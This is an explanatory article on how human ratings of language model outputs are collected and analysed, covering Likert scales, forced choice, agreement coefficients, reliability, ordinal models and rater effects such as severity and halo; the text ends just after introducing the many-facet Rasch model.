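# How Reliable Are Human Ratings of Language Models? Likert Scales, Forced Choice, Rater Expertise and Task Framing

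## What it means to rate a language model's output

In human evaluation of language models, people judge the text a model produces, either by scoring it or by choosing between alternatives. Developers use the judgements to train models and compare versions, and researchers use them to check automatic measures of quality. The methods come partly from psychology and survey research, and partly from natural language generation, the branch of computing that studied machine-written summaries, translations and reports long before chatbots.

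Suppose two language models each summarise a newspaper report that a town council has voted to keep its library open until June while it looks for money. Summary A reads: "The council has voted to close the town library, ending a long dispute over its budget." Summary B reads: "Library open until June. Council seeks money. Vote was on Tuesday." One person reads each summary separately and scores its coherence (how well its sentences fit together) from 1 to 7, giving A a 6 and B a 3. Another person, asked which summary is better, compares the two side by side and picks B because A gets the news wrong.

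Each summary is an output, the two models are the systems, and the people are raters. The first rater's criterion, the quality the question asks about, is coherence. The second rater was given only the word "better" and chose to judge accuracy. The two results conflict, but the 1-to-7 scale may not be the cause, since the person, the format and the question all changed at once. An experiment on human ratings has to vary one of these while holding the others constant.

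Nor does one library story tell anyone much about the systems. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, set out the usual arithmetic. If J systems each summarise N articles, raters face N × J outputs, and a system's score is the average over its N summaries:

system score = (score on article 1 + … + score on article N) / N

So raters judge outputs, while the conclusion concerns systems.

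### The formats

The first rater gave a Likert rating, which is a score for one output on a short ordered scale, usually of 5 or 7 points. This is the most common format in the older literature. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of evaluation problems, cites a count by van der Lee and colleagues in which 82 of 147 studies used it. A continuous slider is similar, but the rater drags a marker along a line, say from 0 to 100, instead of picking one of a few points. With either format, raters have to decide for themselves what a middling summary looks like.

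The second rater made a pairwise comparison, which needs no such standard because the rater judges the outputs against each other. It is the simplest form of forced choice, where the rater must say which output is better. Some interfaces add a tie button, so the choice is no longer strictly forced. In a hybrid method, the comparative rating scale, the rater compares the outputs but answers on a graded scale, for instance from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

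A rater who is given more than two outputs can rank them all. A full ranking of n outputs determines the order of n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give six pairs and ten give 45, but ranking more outputs takes more work. Best-worst scaling reduces the work by having the rater name only the best and worst outputs in a set. With four outputs, this determines the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

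Ratings and forced choices lose different information. If both library summaries had been terrible, the second rater would still have had to choose one, and the record would look the same as a choice between two excellent summaries. A rating does record how good the rater judged a summary to be, but it also reflects the rater's habits, such as a tendency to score low or to stay near the middle. Converting choices into a score for each system takes a further step, usually fitting a statistical model called Bradley-Terry.

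### One Likert item is not a Likert scale

The Likert scale is named after Rensis Likert, an American social psychologist who published a technique for measuring attitudes in 1932. His respondents reacted to a series of statements on the same subject, and the researcher added up their answers. A single statement with its answer options is a Likert item. Strictly, a Likert scale is the sum or average of the answers to all the items.

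A Likert scale for the coherence of the library summaries might have four items: "Each sentence follows from the one before", "The summary jumps between topics", "I could retell the story after one reading" and "The ending fits the beginning". The rater marks agreement with each from 1 to 7, the researcher reverses the numbers for the second statement, and the total runs from 4 to 28. If a rater misreads one statement, the other three limit the effect on the total. Unlike the single question "How coherent is this summary, from 1 to 7?", the four items also let the researcher check whether the answers rise and fall together, as they should if all of them reflect coherence.

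Studies of generated text nearly always ask a single question rather than summing the answers to several. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences and found 37 that used Likert scales, only one of which used the scale as a sum of items. The same confusion occurs in research on human-robot interaction, where *Four Years in Review* (2020) found that 29% of papers called a single item a Likert scale and another 14% gave too little detail about their questionnaires to tell. Some papers use the term in both senses. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) gives the strict definition in a footnote but uses the term loosely in the main text.

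Calling a single question a "Likert scale" often matters little, and *Four Years in Review* concedes that the mistake may not change a study's conclusion. It objects that the word "scale" suggests a more reliable result than one question can give. Amidei and colleagues add that when one person answers several items with the same labels on the same page, the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is arguably the same size each time, so adding the answers makes sense. That assumption has much less support when different people answer one item. Yet only 3 of the 68 papers in their review that treated the points as evenly spaced gave a reason for doing so. In language-model research, "Likert rating" should therefore be read as one answer to one question unless a study describes more.

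### Where the judgements go

Human ratings have their widest effect when developers use them to train language models. Developers collect people's choices between outputs and fit a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which output people will prefer. The reward model can then score any text, and the developers adjust the language model until its outputs score well. Dai and colleagues cite an early example from 2020, in which Stiennon and colleagues used this method for summaries. If the raters favour smooth prose over correct prose, the reward model learns that preference and rewards the language model for it many times without further human review.

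Public leaderboards rank systems by people's choices. On the best known, Arena, a user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, and votes on named models do not count towards the official ranking. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall table with 1527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1520, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news outlet. That gap is within the margin of error and, on the conversion used for chess ratings, means that voters would pick Carbon over Argon about 51 times in 100. Places seven to ten were only two points apart. IT之家 also warns that the table reflects users' subjective preferences, not absolute ability.

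Votes can also affect which models companies release. AI companies test unreleased models on Arena under codenames, often in several variants, and Arena says that users' votes can influence which of them move forward. In an earlier post, when it was called LMArena, it told users that their preferences had already changed which models companies release. Arena sells evaluations to those same companies, so its statements are better evidence that developers consult the votes than of how much the votes affect their decisions.

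Finally, human judgements are the standard for checking automatic judges, including language models prompted to grade outputs. Researchers collect human and automatic scores for the same outputs and compute how closely they correlate. One check is not enough, because the correlation can vary with the type of text. Dai and colleagues report a result by Ramprasad and colleagues (2024) on two types of automatic measure, one built on question answering and one on testing whether the article supports the summary. These measures correlated with human judgements at 0.45 to 0.59 on news, but showed almost no correlation on biomedical text (−0.03 to 0.11). Neither type is a prompted language model, but a language model used as a judge has to pass the same test.

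When automatic measures and human ratings disagree, researchers usually trust the human ratings. Goyal and colleagues found in 2022 that summaries by GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, scored far below those of older specialised systems on automatic measures, but people preferred GPT-3's summaries in direct comparisons. They concluded that the measures were unreliable for such summaries. They may well have been right, but the conclusion follows only if people were judging what the researchers wanted to measure. Gehrmann and colleagues object to this habit of treating human annotation as ground truth, because annotation methods have serious flaws.

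### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and survey researchers start from a very simple model of a measurement:

observed score = true score + error

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a true score to labelling data for machine learning. In psychology the true score describes the person answering, such as how many hours of television they actually watch, whereas in labelling it describes the item being judged. If summary A's true score for coherence is 5 and the rater gives it a 6, the error is +1.

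Reliability is how far a measurement would come out the same if someone repeated it with other raters, outputs or occasions. Classical test theory, the oldest branch of the mathematics of testing, makes this a fraction:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the true scores of a batch of summaries have a variance of 1.5, and errors unrelated to those scores add 0.5, reliability is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75. If the same raters score a batch of summaries that are all about equally good, with a true variance of 0.5, reliability drops to 0.5 even though the raters are just as careful. Reliability therefore depends on both the raters and the material. Researchers estimate it in several ways, including coefficients of agreement between raters.

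Validity, which is separate from reliability, is how well a measurement captures the intended quality. Whether an error lowers reliability or validity depends on the kind of error.

Random error pushes scores up as often as down. It occurs when a rater is tired, skips a line, or hesitates between 4 and 5 and clicks 5. Averaging reduces it at a known rate. If single scores scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 4 independent raters scatters by 0.5, and the average of 25 by 0.2. Systematic error pushes scores in one direction, and averaging does not reduce it. If every rater scores smooth prose one point too high, the average of 25 raters will be close to 6 for a summary that deserves a 5.

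Which errors count as random depends on what a study repeats. Chew and colleagues split the error into three parts:

error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the rater + noise of the occasion

Their examples are claims that people label as true or false. A rater who says one day that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, and denies it on another, shows occasion noise. A rater who lacks medical knowledge and twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures shows a stable tendency. Asking that rater a third time would not help, but asking twenty other people might, if their tendencies differ and roughly cancel out. But an ambiguous or misleading item can bias all twenty in the same direction, and then repeating the question or adding raters will not remove the error.

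Suppose three new raters score both library summaries for accuracy, on the same 1-to-7 scale, without opening the article.

| | Checked against the article | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | Wrong: the library stays open | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Summary B | Correct | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The raters agree perfectly, and three more people who also skip the article would probably give much the same scores, but the ranking is reversed. The raters have consistently measured something, most likely how finished the prose sounds. This could plausibly happen in a real study. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Clark and colleagues in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, tended to judge generated text by its form rather than its content.

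A reliability score does not show whether raters share a bias, and a shared bias can even raise it. If all raters add the same point to every output, the spread of scores and the reliability stay the same. If they all add a point only to polished outputs, the spread can grow, and the extra spread looks like true differences between outputs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, similarly notes that a coding benchmark can yield a mathematically well-behaved scale that actually measures memorisation.

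Validity also requires some agreement about what the criterion means, and researchers have often left that open. Gehrmann and colleagues summarise a review by Howcroft and colleagues of 165 papers on generated text. It found that 279 of 478 questions put to raters came with no definition of the criterion, and that "fluency" covered 15 different things. Written definitions can also differ. Dai and colleagues compare two for factual consistency. One requires, among other things, that the summary reproduce all the facts accurately, while the other requires only that the facts it does convey have support in the source. A rater could reasonably mark a summary down for an omission under the first but not the second, and both sets of scores might still be perfectly repeatable.

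This assumes that a true score exists. One plainly exists for whether the council voted to close the library, but there may not be one for which facts matter most. In a 2019 study by Kryscinski and colleagues, people picked out the most important sentences of a document, and a majority agreed on an average of only 0.6 sentences per document. Chew and colleagues therefore allow for a second version of the model, in which each rater has their own true score and some disagreement reflects real differences between readers rather than error. For example, a summary of a medical consultation can be clear to the doctor but not to the patient. If the doctor gives it a 7 for clarity and the patient gives it a 2, neither has made a mistake, and the average of 4.5 doesn't describe how clear it was to either of them.

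## How rater agreement and reliability are measured

The doctor's and the patient's scores for one summary are five points apart. For a study with hundreds of outputs, researchers want a single number for how far apart the raters are overall. They can choose among several measures, and the same scores can show very poor agreement on one and perfect agreement on another.

### The main coefficients

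Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that guessing also produces agreement. Two people who sort outputs into good and bad by tossing coins will match about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Cohen's kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement the raters would reach if each used the labels as often as before but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative below that. It suits two raters and unordered labels. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more raters.

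Plain kappa is a poor fit for a 7-point scale, because a 6 against a 7 counts as just as bad as a 1 against a 7. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three points costs nine times as much as a gap of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap on the same output) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha has the same shape:

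alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the disagreement among scores for the same output, and De is the disagreement among scores drawn at random from the whole study. Researchers choose how to measure disagreement based on their data. For labels, they can count a match as 0 and a mismatch as 1, and for numerical scores they can use the squared difference. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, notes that Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores, which makes it useful in online studies where nobody rates every output. Cronbach's alpha is a different measure that shows how closely the answers to several items go together, as in the four-item coherence scale described earlier.

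The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) suits numerical scores and goes back to variance:

ICC = output variance / (output variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Output variance comes from real differences between outputs, rater variance comes from some raters consistently scoring higher than others, and residual variance is everything else. The intraclass correlation measures absolute agreement when it includes all three. The consistency version omits rater variance, so a uniformly strict rater does not lower the coefficient.

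Suppose one rater scores five summaries 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and another scores the same summaries 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

| Measure | Data it suits | Value for the five summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Labels, two raters | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered labels, two raters | −0.19 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Ordered scores, two raters | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, with squared gaps | Numerical scores, any number of raters, missing scores allowed | 0.80 |
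| ICC, absolute agreement | Numerical scores, two or more raters | 0.83 |
| ICC, consistency | Numerical scores, when only relative standing matters | 1.00 |

Raters can rank summaries identically without ever giving the same score, so "agreement was 0.8" means little unless the report names the measure. In *Agreement is overrated* (2019), Amidei, Piwek and Willis found that only 24 of 135 papers on generated text reported agreement at all, and nine of those used a coefficient that did not suit the data.

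### When nearly all the outputs are alike

Two raters sort 100 outputs into good and bad and agree on 92 of them. Whether that is impressive depends on the batch.

| Batch | Both say good | Both say bad | Disagreements | Po | Pe | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good | 90 | 2 | 4 and 4 | 0.92 | 0.887 | 0.29 |
| Evenly mixed | 46 | 46 | 4 and 4 | 0.92 | 0.500 | 0.84 |

In the mostly good batch, each rater calls 94 outputs good, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887. The raters' agreement could exceed chance by at most 0.113, and it exceeds it by 0.033.

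In real data, kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary specialists who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed nearly every dog. Rebalancing the data while keeping agreement at 88% raised kappa to 0.77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives an example with 90% agreement and a negative kappa of −0.05.

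The low value is often fair, although statisticians call this a paradox. In the mostly good batch, each rater flagged six outputs as bad, and the other rater confirmed only two of the six. Despite 92% overall agreement, that is a concern if the raters are meant to catch bad outputs, but not if the goal is only to learn whether most outputs are fine. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each label, which here gives 96% for "good" and 33% for "bad".

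Some statisticians prefer coefficients that are less sensitive to skew. Gwet's AC1, for example, gives 0.91 for the mostly good batch and 0.84 for the mixed one, which reverses their order. Shankar and Bangdiwala favour another, the B-statistic, partly because it stays close to raw agreement when one label dominates. That seems a doubtful advantage, since raw agreement needed correcting in the first place.

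With forced choices, kappa can depend on how the researcher records the answers. Suppose the 100 items are pairs, each with one answer from an old model and one from a new model, and both raters prefer the new model in 90 pairs and the old one in 2. Their choices have a kappa of 0.29 when recorded as "old" or "new". If the new model's answer appeared on the left in a random half of the pairs, the same choices have a kappa of about 0.84 when recorded as "left" or "right".

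The reliability of ratings also drops when scores vary little, as it did earlier when all the summaries were about equally good. If two scores for the same output have an average squared gap of 1, and two scores drawn at random have one of 5, alpha is 0.80. If nearly all scores lie between 5 and 7, the random gap might be only 1.25, which makes alpha 0.20 even though the gap for the same output is still 1. This matters more as systems improve. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, left fluency out of their experiments because recent systems already wrote so fluently that they were hard to tell apart. Adding some deliberately damaged outputs would raise alpha, but raters who notice the damage might still be unable to tell two good systems apart.

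### Single outputs and whole systems

All these coefficients, in their basic form, describe one rater's score for one output. Most studies use averages, which are more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters when a single rater's reliability is r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the reliability of a single rating, r, is 0.25, the error variance is three times the true variance. Averaging three raters' scores divides the error variance by three, making it equal to the true variance, so reliability rises to 0.50. With nine raters, the error variance is a third of the true variance and reliability is 0.75. Reaching 0.90 takes 27 raters.

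Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on a well-known dataset in which 13 people scored the similarity of the two words in each of 353 pairs. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of 13 had 0.95, as the formula predicts. They then repeated the collection twice with new online workers. Single ratings from the two repetitions agreed at 0.574, and the 13-person averages agreed at 0.940, where the formula had predicted 0.946. Wong and Paritosh criticize researchers who use averages for usually reporting only the reliability of single ratings, and ask them to report both figures.

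The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent, so it gives no warning of a bias they all share.

Comparing systems adds a second kind of averaging, over outputs. Suppose one system's summaries are truly half a point better, and single scores vary around each system's average with a standard deviation of 1.5. With one score per system, the measured difference between the systems has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, roughly four times the true difference. With 200 summaries per system, each scored by a different rater, that standard deviation falls to 0.15. The study can then detect the difference even if two raters would often disagree about any given summary. Conversely, three raters may agree perfectly about ten articles, but ten other articles might favour the other system.

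System-level reliability therefore needs its own measure. The direct way is to run the study twice, and split-half reliability is a substitute that needs only one study. Steen and Markert randomly divided their judgements into two groups that shared neither raters nor articles, computed each system's average score in each group and correlated the two sets of averages. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the mean correlation. For coherence ratings it was 0.96, although alpha was only 0.22.

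Each half contains only half the data, so the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 is used to estimate the reliability of the whole study. It raises a split-half correlation of 0.60, for example, to 0.75. Split-half figures also depend on which systems are compared. Steen and Markert compared five sets of summaries, so each correlation used only five points. With so few points, one very poor system can produce a high correlation even when the order of the other four is uncertain.

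### The argument that agreement is overrated

If averages can be reliable when raters disagree, low agreement may not be a defect. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, go further and argue that very high agreement about generated text can be a bad sign. They had tried to write guidelines for judging human-written and software-generated questions about a paragraph. After they had revised the guidelines several times, seven people judged ten questions on four criteria and then discussed their answers one by one. Agreement stayed below 0.67 on every criterion and was as low as 0.11 on one.

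The discussions showed that many of the differences came from how people read. Some British raters found "in what city" awkward and wanted "which". A scrambled question about the incarnations of a Time Lord made sense only to people who knew the television series *Doctor Who*. One rater would not accept that a book printed in Paris had been published there. Amidei and colleagues conclude that guidelines can remove such differences only by restricting how raters interpret language, and that developers who tune a system to the resulting scores will move it away from natural, varied language. They propose an expected range of agreement for each task. Agreement above that range suggests that the instructions were too restrictive.

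Ten questions and seven raters, two of whom co-wrote the paper, are not enough evidence to establish a ceiling on agreement. Amidei and colleagues also cite a study by Sampson and Babarczy in which two experts annotated English grammar using a 449-page manual and still disagreed. But Sampson and Babarczy concluded that agreement was limited mainly by the difficulty of following a well-defined scheme, which sounds more like human error than like people reading the same text in many different ways.

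*Agreement is overrated* proposes that researchers report correlation alongside agreement, because a strict and a lenient rater can disagree on every score and still rank the outputs alike. In its clearest example, three experts scored 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, below the usual threshold, but gamma, a rank correlation, was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the third scored systematically higher than the second, and the second higher than the first.

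That contrast comes partly from how the two coefficients are calculated. Fleiss' kappa counts any difference between two scores as full disagreement, while gamma leaves out tied pairs, which are common on a 4-point scale. A weighted coefficient would probably fall in between. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, had the more basic objection that correlation shows whether one rater's scores predict another's, not whether they are the same. This need not matter for comparing systems if every rater scores every system equally often, because a strict rater then lowers all the systems' scores alike. But if each rater sees only some of the systems, strictness can change the ranking.

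### When disagreement is information

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, treat disagreement between raters as noise when a question has an objective answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. For a question without one, such as whether a joke is funny, they treat disagreement as reflecting valid differences and say researchers should keep the individual judgements rather than reduce them to a majority vote.

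By that standard, some of the cases that Amidei and colleagues collected are information and others are noise. A preference for "which" over "what" is information about readers. Not knowing *Doctor Who* is information if the text is for the general public, but mostly noise if it is for fans. Some raters simply made a mistake when they approved a question about the "Palace of Four Windows", because they had not noticed that the paragraph said "Winds". Amidei and colleagues list this as a difference in attention to detail.

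Where no answer key exists, a researcher can look for signs that a disagreement is stable. A real preference should return when the same person judges the output again, which is a question of test-retest consistency. It may also differ between groups of people. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, measure this by having two groups judge the same items:

similarity of the groups = agreement between groups / √(agreement within group 1 × agreement within group 2)

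Suppose agreement is 0.30 within each group. If agreement between the groups is also 0.30, the similarity is 1, and the groups are interchangeable on average, even though raters within each group disagree. If it is 0.15, the similarity is 0.5, and the groups hold different views. Wong and colleagues developed the method for data such as their 4 million judgements of facial expressions by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. A similarity of 1 does not prove that the remaining disagreement is noise, because both groups may contain the same mixture of tastes.

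Novikova, Dušek and Rieser showed in *RankME* (2018) that ratings became significantly more consistent when raters compared outputs with one another on a continuous scale. At least some of the earlier disagreement must have come from the rating method, since a person's taste does not depend on the answer form. But more agreement is not always an improvement. Godwin and Piwek let three raters discuss the criteria between rounds, and agreement on one criterion reached 0.94. Amidei and colleagues reply that a small group can settle on an understanding of the criteria that other groups would not share. One could test this by training two groups separately and measuring the agreement between them.

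### Cut-offs and comparisons

Researchers often describe agreement coefficients in words. In 1977, Landis and Koch called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". In 1980, Krippendorff advised discarding data with agreement below 0.67 and treating anything from there up to 0.80 as tentative. Data with agreement of 0.65 would therefore be "substantial" on the first scale but discarded under the second. Neither scale is based on evidence about how much disagreement is acceptable for a particular conclusion.

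Researchers still use verbal labels for levels of agreement. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), three raters scored the correctness of 43 answers from a university chatbot on a scale from 0 to 2. The same scores gave an ordinal alpha of 0.687, an average weighted kappa of 0.60 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.519, so the paper labels the agreement "substantial / moderate".

How much agreement is enough depends on the task and on how the scores will be used. Wong and colleagues report that agreement in preference evaluations typically lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so a fixed threshold of 0.6 would exclude most of them. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for classroom research, accepts about 0.4 where the truth is uncertain or large datasets average out errors, and recommends about 0.8 where definitions leave no room for judgement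 and mistakes have serious consequences. For ratings of language models, 0.3 may be plenty if each system's score averages hundreds of judgements, but it is too low if one person alone decides whether a medical answer is safe.

Passing a threshold doesn't make the labels a safe standard for checking an automatic judge either. Resnick and colleagues imagine human labels that are right 90% of the time. A perfect automatic judge would match 90% of them, but so could a judge that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeats all the human errors and adds as many of its own. Consistent automatic judges can also miss differences that human experts detect. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 148 design teams in which expert raters gave lower creativity scores to teams that received AI help late rather than early. A panel of ten language models did not detect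 the difference, although its ratings were internally consistent.

Comparing coefficients across formats is even riskier, because the number of categories alone can change them. Amidei and colleagues cite a study by Ng and colleagues in which people labelled the meanings of 53 nouns. Merging similar meanings, from an average of 7.6 per noun to 4, raised kappa from 0.463 to 0.862 without any improvement in the raters' judgment. Chance agreement is about 50% for a balanced two-way choice but only about 14% for seven equally common scores. A weighted kappa also gives credit for near misses, which a two-way choice cannot record.

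Comparing the reliability of ratings with the kappa of forced choices can be misleading, because the two can differ even when both come from the same impressions. Suppose two raters' scores have a reliability of 0.50, their impressions follow a normal distribution, and in a forced choice each rater picks the output that made the better impression. They will pick the same output in two thirds of pairs, which is a kappa of 0.33. On the Landis and Koch scale, their ratings would be "moderate" and their choices only "fair".

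## What a Likert score records and how raters' habits distort it

Most of the calculations so far treated scores as ordinary numbers, as if the gap between 6 and 7 were the same size as the gap between 3 and 4. But a rater who clicks 6 claims only that the summary is better than one that deserves a 5 and worse than one that deserves a 7. The sizes of those steps are unknown and may differ between raters.

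### Averaging scores that only give an order

Data are ordinal when the numbers give only an order, and interval when equal differences between the numbers also mean equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius. Both terms come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose levels of measurement most psychology students still learn, as Williams notes in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021).

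In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on people's choices between summaries and also had people rate summaries from 1 to 7. Their instructions for rating accuracy show how uneven the steps on a scale can be. A summary gets a 7 if nothing in it is incorrect or misleading, at most a 5 if it contains any unsupported statement, however small, and a 4 if it contains a substantial one. The scale therefore puts two points between no error and a small one, but only one point between a small error and a substantial one.

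Suppose a reader values a summary with no errors at 10, one with a trivial error at 9 and one with a serious error at 3. Two systems each summarise two articles.

| | Accuracy scores | Average score | Average value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 7 and 4 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| System D | 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

System C has the higher average score, although the reader is much better off with D. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* gives a mathematical condition under which averaging reverses the true preference between two systems. It adds that z-scoring, a common correction, does not solve the problem. Z-scoring subtracts a rater's average from each score and divides by that rater's standard deviation, which shifts and rescales the whole scale but does not even out its steps.

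An ordered logit model does not assume equal steps. It supposes that the rater forms an impression somewhere on a continuous line, and that thresholds cut the line into segments, one for each score. A 7-point scale has six thresholds, and the model estimates their positions from the data:

probability of a score above k = 1 / (1 + e^(threshold k − quality))

An ordered probit model does the same with a slightly different curve. Both models measure the difference between two systems as a distance along the line instead of a number of points. The table shows three improvements of one unit each on a line with thresholds at −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0.

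| Change in quality | Change in average score | Change in the share of 7s |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | 3.55 to 4.45 | 5% to 12% |
| 0 to 1 | 6.04 to 6.54 | 50% to 73% |
| 2 to 3 | 6.81 to 6.92 | 88% to 95% |

The average rises by 0.9 points near the middle of the scale and by 0.1 near the top. A researcher who looked only at averages would think the improvement near the top was much smaller.

The averages still rise every time. If two systems' outputs vary equally around their typical quality, averaging cannot reverse their order in this model. It only misstates the gap and makes it harder to detect. The order can reverse only if the spreads differ, as they do for the erratic system C and the steady system D. The basic ordered logit model also assumes equal spread, so a researcher who suspects the spreads differ has to let the model estimate a separate one for each system.

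Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, estimated how many real differences researchers miss by treating scores as interval data. They fitted ordered probit models to six sets of real ratings of generated text, then used the estimated thresholds and variances to simulate experiments comparing two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 outputs per system and 3 or 10 raters per output. They analysed each simulated experiment with an ordinal and a linear mixed-effects model, both of which allow for differences between raters and between outputs. In every setup, the ordinal model detected the true difference more often than the linear model, and with 50 outputs per system it did about as well as the linear model with 100.

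The advantage was largest when the true difference was small and the ratings noisy. Small differences are common; of the 12 that Howcroft and Rieser estimated from real data, 9 were smaller than three quarters of the average distance between neighbouring thresholds. However, the simulated scores came from an ordinal model, so the ordinal analysis was correct by construction. The simulation shows how much worse the interval assumption makes the analysis if raters behave roughly as the ordinal model describes, but it can't show that they do.

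Other researchers defend averaging. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) reports mean ratings and cites methodologists who endorse the practice, one of whom wrote that researchers can use it "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". The example of systems C and D shows that this claim is too strong. Averages are probably harmless when the systems differ clearly, their outputs vary to a similar degree and the scores stay away from both ends of the scale. Good language models often don't meet the last condition because their scores are near the top.

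### Ceilings, extra points and labels

A ceiling effect occurs when so many outputs get the top score that the scale no longer separates good from better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 45% of the best model's summaries of Reddit posts got the top overall score of 7, compared with 23% of human-written summaries and 20% of summaries by a model of the same size trained without human feedback. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the problem has probably grown on easy tasks.

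If a scale is given more points, raters may not be able to use them. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a hate speech questionnaire with ten questions, nine of which had five answer options. For some questions, the estimated thresholds between options were in the wrong order, which means that at least one option was never the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. The researchers who built the dataset therefore merged options. Of the nine questions, two kept all five options and four, including those on violence and genocide, ended up with two.

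Agreement coefficients can miss this problem. When nine language models answered the same questionnaire, the thresholds for the violence question were again out of order, yet Krippendorff's alpha for that question was 0.758. A study with five or seven options should therefore check whether raters distinguish that many levels. Rating hate speech is very different from rating coherence or helpfulness, though, so the result doesn't mean that two options are enough for rating summaries.

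Verbal labels help fix what the points on a scale mean, but researchers often label only some of them. Stiennon and colleagues described scores of 1, 4 and 7 for each criterion, plus 5 for accuracy, and left raters to work out 2 and 3. Their accuracy instructions referred raters confused about when to use 6 to a list of frequently asked questions. Fuller instructions seem to reduce noise. In one of the datasets that Howcroft and Rieser used, new raters received clear definitions, guidance and training before scoring restaurant descriptions from an earlier study, and they agreed with one another more than the original raters had. Because all three changed together, the effect of the definitions alone is unknown.

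### Severity, centrality and halo

Raters have scoring habits even when the points on the scale are well labelled. Eckes's *Rater effects* describes the main ones from research on educational testing. A severe rater consistently scores lower than other raters or a benchmark, whatever the output, and a lenient rater scores higher. Eckes calls severity or leniency generally the most pervasive and damaging habit. A rater who shows centrality stays near the middle of the scale, for instance by using only 3, 4 and 5 out of 7, which makes good and bad systems look alike.

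In a halo effect, a rater's overall impression affects their scores on criteria they should judge separately. A rater who likes the polished prose of library summary A might give it 6s for coherence, coverage and accuracy, even though it gets the news wrong.

Rater severity distorts results most when different people rate different systems. Suppose one system's summary deserves a 5 and another's deserves a 4. If the first goes to a harsh rater who takes a point off everything, and the second to a lenient rater who adds a point to everything, the better summary gets a 4 and the worse one gets a 5.

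| | Harsh rater | Lenient rater | Average if both rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better system | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Worse system | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If the harsh rater sees only the better system and the lenient rater sees only the worse one, the better system gets a 4 and the worse one gets a 5. Collecting 200 summaries per system would not help, because severity is a systematic error. If both people rate both systems, the better system gets the higher average. A forced choice also cancels severity, because one person judges both outputs.

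Raters sometimes differ little in severity. In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues found almost no difference between two experts who judged 249 answers from a chatbot that helps programming students. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) analysed a set of English essays on which two trained people differed in severity by about 1% of the score range. The severity of language models scoring essays varied 8 to 15 times as much as that of trained people.

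### The many-facet Rasch model

Researchers often can't have everyone rate every system. They can still try to remove severity afterwards with a statistical model, and a popular choice in educational testing is the many-facet Rasch model. It predicts how likely a rater is to give an output the score k rather than the score just below it:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = output quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − category threshold

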